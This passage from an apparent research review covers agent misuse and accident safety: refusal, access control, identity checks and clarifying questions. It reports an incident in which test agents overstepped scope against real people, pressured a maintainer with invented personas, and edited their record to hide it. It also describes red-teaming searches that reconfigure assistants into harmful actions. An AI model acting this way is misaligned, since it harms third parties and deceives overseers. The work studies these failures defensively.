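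Safe completions limit gap-filling directly, because the model withholds mainly expert detail. Experts can supply that detail themselves, so the method should reduce uplift most for novices, although Yuan and colleagues did not test novices with harmful aims. Honest novices lose the same details and cannot replace them either.

The method may not carry over easily to agents, because an agent can't partly send a message or partly buy a product the way a chatbot can answer in general terms. The nearest equivalent would be to do only the harmless steps, such as drafting an email without sending it. Yuan and colleagues tested only written answers, and the phone agents that recognised harmful tasks but carried them out anyway suggest that safety training on text may not be enough. Sun and colleagues did restore some refusals by adjusting the internal units that respond to harmful content, with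 little effect on speed.

### Short requests and honest operators

A one-sentence request gives the agent few clues about the operator's purpose. "Find a security flaw in this program" could come from the program's maintainer or from someone who wants to break into it. If both send the same words and the same files, the agent cannot tell them apart, however good it is at inference.

Some acts become harmful only through repetition. Sun and colleagues include tasks such as liking posts in bulk and reporting a rival's account many times, where each step looks like ordinary use. They found that simple defences reduced openly harmful behaviour but did little to stop fake reviews and fake traffic.

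Even a good screen for harmful requests blocks many honest operators when attackers are rare. Suppose a million operators ask an agent to find a flaw, and 100 of them are attackers. A screen that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of honest operators would block 90 attackers and 9,999 honest operators, or about 111 honest operators for each attacker. These numbers are invented, but any rare form of misuse produces the same problem.

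Context can help a good deal. If the agent can see that an operator maintains the program, it might wrongly stop only 0.1% of honest operators. That is about 1,000 people, or 11 for each attacker it blocks. But attackers can fake context, and honest operators may not want an agent searching their files for signs of guilt.

Whether such a screen is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Refusing 111 honest people to stop one attacker is reasonable if the attacker might start an epidemic, but not if the attacker wants to post a fake restaurant review. Wrongful refusals also hurt some people more than others. A security professional whose agent refuses can do the work by hand, but a small shop owner who wants to check their own website may have no other way to do it.

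### Limiting who has access

A developer that can't tell a user's purpose from a request can decide in advance who gets access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it first released only to a selected group under a programme called Project Glasswing. The same skill is useful for attack and defence, so the limited release is meant to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues hope that defenders can repair the most important software before models with similar abilities become widely available.

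Limiting a whole model to approved organisations also denies everyone else its help with harmless work. In the example above, if only a tenth of honest operators belonged to approved organisations, the scheme would turn away about 900,000 honest operators to keep out 100 attackers. Developers could reduce this loss by restricting access to the model's help in one field and leaving the rest open.

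Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a model in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small removable modules to a language model, one for each restricted field. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part learns from it only some of the time. The developer can then switch the module off for anyone without permission to use it.

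The researchers first tested the idea on children's stories, with some topics standing in for restricted fields. They measured performance on each topic as the share of normal training compute an ordinary model would need to predict those stories as well as the tested model did. For topics with the module switched on, the average was 95%, compared with 96% for separate models trained on filtered text. For one topic with the module off, it was 61%, compared with 65% for filtering.

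The team then trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The results again came close to those of separate filtered models, which needed five training runs instead of one. The method still worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related way to get a restricted and an unrestricted version from one run, tested only on models of 254 million parameters or fewer.

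The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers, while most of the code was used to train the shared part of the model. If skill at finding flaws comes from general ability with code, as Carlini and colleagues say, switching off a module like this would leave much of that skill in place. The modules also divide knowledge by subject, not purpose, so a virologist with permission gets the dangerous parts of virology along with the useful ones.

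O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a developer trains a model without dangerous knowledge and lets trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. A filtered model can still use information it is given. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, but it would be an advantage here because the developer controls the database.

### What an identity check can establish

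An identity check can establish someone's name, employer and qualifications. It gives the developer a person to contact, or report to the police, if something goes wrong. It should also keep out many anonymous novices, the people gap-filling may help most.

Vetting users cannot establish what they intend to do. A malicious insider with the right qualifications would pass, and so might the computing student in Anthropic's cases who had interned at a security company. Vetting also doesn't prove who is using the account later, since an attacker may steal an approved user's agent installation. Developers would still need to monitor what approved users do.

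A check on a person's employer also excludes independent researchers, hobbyists and people in countries whose institutions the developer doesn't recognise. The argument for such checks is reasonable but has little data behind it. None of the studies described here measured how many attackers the checks stop or how many honest people they exclude.

### Models that anyone can download

Access limits stop working once a similar model is available with open weights, since its developer can't control who downloads it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. A limited release therefore delays wider access, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

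Refusals are also unreliable in open models, because anyone with the weights can train them away. The remaining option is to remove the capability before release, either by filtering the training data or by publishing the model without its restricted modules. Roland and colleagues found that a model with a module removed resisted fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data, but they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens and expected that more would partly restore the capability.

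Fine-tuning takes some skill, but novices don't need that skill if one skilled person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the model for others to download. An agent might also be able to do the fine-tuning for them, since training a model is the kind of computer work that agents already do.

### Which separation works in which field

The best evidence for removing specialist knowledge comes from biology, where several teams have shown that filtering can do this with little loss of unrelated abilities. These teams used fairly small models and harmless substitute topics, and giving a model access to search may undo part of the benefit. For closed models, safe completions add a second safeguard, and OpenAI included biological risk directly in its tests of them.

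In cybersecurity, removal has much weaker support, because finding flaws seems to depend on general skill with code. Limiting access makes more sense, since it can give defenders a head start on repairing software. But so far the evidence shows only that developers can restrict access, not how much harm this prevents.

Fraud, harassment and similar acts require little specialist knowledge that a developer could remove from a model, and no developer could limit the ability to write messages to a few approved people, so the remaining option is for the model to refuse. Refusal has worked in tests on openly harmful tasks. For example, one model in Sun and colleagues' study refused far more often when it had to reflect on its own output. But there is little evidence that refusal works for harmful requests that look the same as honest ones.

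## Would agents that ask more and assume less be safer?

Having agents ask more and assume less may not make them safer against both accidents and misuse. Most people who give an agent a vague request mean no harm, but the agent can still do damage if it guesses wrongly what they want. The evidence on such accidents favours checking a few kinds of action carefully over asking more questions in general. When a novice has harmful aims, extra questions may do nothing to stop them and may even help them succeed.

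### Accidents that begin with an ordinary request

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a whole computer. In one case, a user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent changes the login settings for the entire machine, which makes every account easier to break into.

To find such cases, the researchers started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a set of everyday computer jobs. A language model proposed a plausible harm for each task, then reworded the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models checked that the new wording still sounded like a real request, could be read safely and did not ask for the harm. An agent then carried out the reworded instruction. If nothing went wrong, the first model reworded the original instruction again, up to ten times. The table shows how often this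 search ended in harm, as judged by a language model.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (smaller sample) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These are not accident rates for everyday use, because the search was designed to find failures and had ten chances to find each one. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The automatic judge also somewhat over-reported harm. Three researchers reviewed a selection of the harms it had reported and confirmed 79.5% of them. But the problem also affects other models. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 instructions that people had verified. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions led to unsafe behavior at least once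 in three attempts.

Underspecification was one trigger, and giving the agent too much freedom was another. The paper doesn't report how much harm each caused. Vague requests to clean something up, for example, led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues also found that agents did not reliably preserve data, keep changes narrow or grant the least access needed. These are expert details, because any competent administrator would handle them without being told. The agent in the login case needed to fill the gap better, and a question about login settings might have meant little to a user who had never configured a server.

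Personal assistants can also cause accidents because their owners leave them standing instructions. *CONTRA*, a July 2026 study unrelated to the method of the same name for choosing questions about code, examined assistants modelled on OpenClaw. These assistants read files that describe their owner, their own personality and their regular duties, and they learn to use new services from downloadable instructions called skills.

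Jonathan Nöther and two colleagues took the 473 most downloaded skills from a public library and had a language model propose harmful actions an assistant might take with each, for a total of 1,590 actions. They then ran a search that edited the assistant's files and tasks, trying up to 125 versions, to find harmless-looking settings in which the assistant would take the harmful action unprompted. All the tools were simulated. The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and a separate model rated 91.8% of the successful settings as harmless.

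Refusal training offered little protection here. Of a subset of 309 actions, the assistant carried out 1.3% when the user directly told it to and 38.2% after the search had changed its settings.

Incomplete or ambiguous instructions occasionally led the assistant to choose the most extreme reading without checking and delete files or messages in bulk. *CONTRA* gives no rate for this. In its detailed example of mass deletion, on the messaging service Slack, the edited files left things out but also presented deletion as "Digital Hygiene", discouraged the assistant from asking for confirmation and scheduled regular clean-ups. Of the successful searches, 68.7% involved changes to the list of regular duties, which the assistant works through with nobody present. The assistant was generally reluctant to contact its owner at those times.

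### When the instructions don't forbid something

A missing instruction also played a part in an incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a practice network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

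AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not specifically told the agents to stay off the wider internet or avoid deceiving people. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. In those runs, an agent that stopped to report that the task looked impossible would have exposed the mistake.

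Missing information can't explain everything, though, because some agents overstepped even with workable instructions. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to describe as a misunderstanding. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI's planned remedies include checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, limiting internet access more tightly, and monitoring tests live. The last two would work even if the agent didn't ask questions.

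### Checking an action before it takes effect

A check just before an irreversible action is the last chance to prevent an accident, and it can catch a wrong guess that the agent made much earlier. ProvenanceGuard (She et al.) stops a tool call before it takes effect and looks for evidence that the user wanted it. It checks payments, messages, edits and deletions, but ignores tools that only read information, such as searches. Developers have to label which tools can change something.

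A language model performs three checks. First, it determines whether the tool suits the agent's current step. If the user said to request $30 from Daniel, the tool for sending money would fail. Second, it traces each setting that should come from the request or earlier results back to its source, so an amount of $300 would also fail. Third, without seeing the agent's choice, it judges whether the context supports only one action. Hiding the choice makes the model less likely to invent a justification for it. If a check fails, the guard blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user what to do.

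She and colleagues compared the guard with a model given a single prompt to judge whether the action was what the user wanted. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Result | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions missed, requests with missing information (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Unwanted actions missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
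| Correct runs interrupted, requests with missing information (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, office tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The guard was very good at noticing missing information but less good at catching other mistakes. With GPT-5 doing the checking, it missed more unwanted actions in the office tasks than the single prompt did, 7.4% against 2.3%. The evidence on needless interruptions is thin, because the difference in the third row is about one run out of 34. The office tasks in the last row are a larger sample, but an agent may have succeeded there by a lucky guess, in which case interrupting it was reasonable.

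How annoying the guard's interruptions would be depends on how often agents make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs contain an unwanted action. At the rates measured on requests with missing information, the guard would catch 49 of them and interrupt about 138 of the 950 correct jobs, or nearly three needless interruptions for each mistake caught. That may be acceptable for payments but not for renaming files. The guard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the single prompt. With a fast model, it took about three seconds.

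The guard doesn't check text that the agent writes, such as the body of an email. It also takes the agent's own plan as its starting point. If an agent decided that a restricted account required new settings for the whole machine, the guard might approve the change because it fit the plan.

### The best time for a question

A question just before a payment can prevent a wrong payment, but it may come too late to save the rest of the work. The timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues covered 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and more than 6,000 runs. The researchers timed each answer as a percentage of the steps an agent usually took with full instructions. In the short tool-use tasks described earlier, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. Delay mattered less for other kinds of missing information and other kinds of work, as the table shows.

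| Task and missing information | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, input | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Software repair, goal | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Software repair, input | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Software repair, constraint | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

(Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.)

The safer conclusion is that early answers are usually better and that the penalty for delay depends on the task. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. In software repair, however, even the latest answers helped. The clearest case of harm from a late answer is the missing input in tool-use tasks, where the difference between 0.25 and 0.33 is about two cases out of 28.

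Delay also wasted work. In the simulated office tasks, when the answer came 10% of the way through, a fully informed agent would have taken all the earlier steps too. When the answer came 90% of the way through, a fully informed agent would have skipped 21.7% of the earlier steps.

Gulati and colleagues measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they caused harm, and the best time to ask may be different for preventing harm than for finishing tasks. A question asked just before an agent deletes a folder prevents the loss as well as one asked at the start, even if the agent is 90% of the way through the task. But an agent writing a report for the board should ask which quarter to use before it builds anything. Asking before starting work and asking before a destructive action are separate habits, and an agent with only the first could still delete the wrong folder.

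Agents also ask less when they think the operator is busy. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tool-use tasks with several descriptions of the operator, 300 times for each description. The agent asked 266 questions when the operator was described as a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when the operator was described as a busy executive. The executive's description also included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so the agent was partly following an order.

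The extra questions helped less. Compared with having no one to ask, the agent's score for partial progress rose by 16.7 percentage points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor. The 124 questions it asked the executive therefore added about 0.13 of a point each, and the supervisor received 142 more, which added about 0.06 each. The agent kept much of the benefit when it had reason to be selective. But a short note in the instructions was enough to change how often it asked, and anyone can write such a note, including someone who doesn't want the agent to ask.

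### OpenAI's rules on asking

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It separately discusses mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task, and recommends reducing their impact by controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

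OpenAI therefore wants its agents to decide whether to ask based on the consequences of a wrong assumption, rather than ask about everything they don't know. The expected-value rule for asking also takes those consequences into account. An agent can fill in a missing heading in a draft without asking, but it should probably ask if a payment has no recipient. The rules leave much to the model's judgement, and they describe what OpenAI wants rather than what its models do.

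An earlier version of the Spec gave fairly low priority to the rule about questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the instruction to state assumptions and ask when appropriate as a guideline, which context can override. This makes sense for an executive who doesn't want interruptions. It also means that the questions are a service the operator can decline, so they don't act as a barrier to the operator.

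### Questions put to a harmful novice

None of the studies described so far measured how clarifying questions affect novices with harmful aims, so this part of the argument is inference.

Asking about a private detail would stop almost no operators, since they can answer in a few words, and the answer makes the plan more likely to work. In the ten-choice model, a novice working with the 95% agent gets each expert choice right 96% of the time. When two of the ten choices were private details and the agent asked about each only 61% of the time, the novice's chance of success was 27%. It would rise to 72% if the agent always asked and the novice always answered correctly. Training agents to notice missing private details would therefore make them more useful to this operator as well as to everyone else.

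The answer may still reveal the aim, but that protects nobody unless the agent then refuses.

Checking actions against the request has the same weakness. She et al. designed their guard for well-meaning users and left harmful requests outside its scope. The guard should catch inventions like the one Sun et al. saw, in which a phone agent made up a medical diagnosis to obtain a prescription, because nothing in the user's request supports the diagnosis. But if the agent then asks whether to use that diagnosis, a malicious user can say yes. The user is then responsible for the lie, which helps an investigator who later reads the log, but the purchase still goes through.

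Questions about expert details are a more promising obstacle. A cheesemaker who has never exported anything can't say which customs code applies, and a harmful novice would be equally stuck if the agent needed a comparable answer. The effect depends on what the novice does next. Suppose the agent asks the operator to make two of the ten choices, and each of the other eight is still right 96% of the time.

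| How the novice responds to the two questions | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Answers from own knowledge, right 20% of the time | 3% |
| Looks up the answers, right 50% of the time | 18% |
| Replies "you decide", and the agent is right 95% of the time | 65% |

A novice who tries to answer the agent's questions nearly always ruins the plan, while one who admits ignorance loses almost nothing. The questions would therefore mainly obstruct overconfident people. If an agent is willing to decide for itself, its only reason to ask is to let an expert state a preference.

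When a question isn't about a removed detail, the simulated operator in Pu and colleagues' tests replies much as the novice in the last row does, with some version of "you decide." That is a sensible design for a harmless benchmark, and it shows how ordinary the reply is. An agent that treated the reply as suspicious would suspect many managers who are just busy.

Users can also learn from an agent's questions. When asked "Which customs code should I put on the form?", the cheesemaker learns that the form needs a customs code and what to search for. A multiple-choice question also supplies the possible answers. Novices often fail because they don't know which choices matter, and a series of good questions would give them a list. This is a drawback of asking about expert details in a dangerous field, because the agent could reveal the outline of a plan without ever supplying the answers. If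 the agent has recognised the danger, it would do better to decline without explaining which details are missing.

Evaluators could test this by giving novices an unfamiliar but harmless job, such as the cheese export, and comparing an agent that asks about expert details with one that decides them silently. Some novices would have to answer every question themselves, while others could let the agent choose. If those who had to answer learned enough from the questions to finish the job with a web search, questions would be a poor barrier in dangerous fields too.

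### Which restraints are worth their cost

An agent could refuse to accept "you decide" and insist on a competent answer before continuing. This would stop some novices with harmful aims, but it would stop honest novices at the same point. The percentages in the table above are the same whether the person is exporting cheese or planning an attack. Experts with harmful aims would answer and continue. The policy would remove much of an agent's value to untrained people doing ordinary work, while adding little safety.

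Untrained people shouldn't attempt some jobs, such as rewiring a building, even with good intentions. An agent that insists on a qualified person for these jobs protects the honest novice from injury and denies the rare malicious one a complete plan. Because the agent usually can't tell the two apart, it has to base the restriction on the danger of the work itself.

For private details, asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess would be hard to undo or would affect somebody else. Confirming the hotel and price before an agent pays a deposit takes a manager a few seconds and may save the whole deposit. Asking in such cases makes the agent both safer and more useful, although almost all of the safety is protection against accidents. An assistant that runs scheduled tasks while its owner sleeps can get a similar benefit by finishing the reversible part, such as listing the files it would delete,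 and leaving the deletion until morning.

Better assumptions can prevent many accidents without more questions. An agent can, without asking, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, change the settings of only one account, and request only the access it needs. These habits help an honest novice most, because a novice wouldn't have known to ask for them. They do very little to stop an operator who wants to cause damage, because that operator can tell the agent to delete everything permanently.
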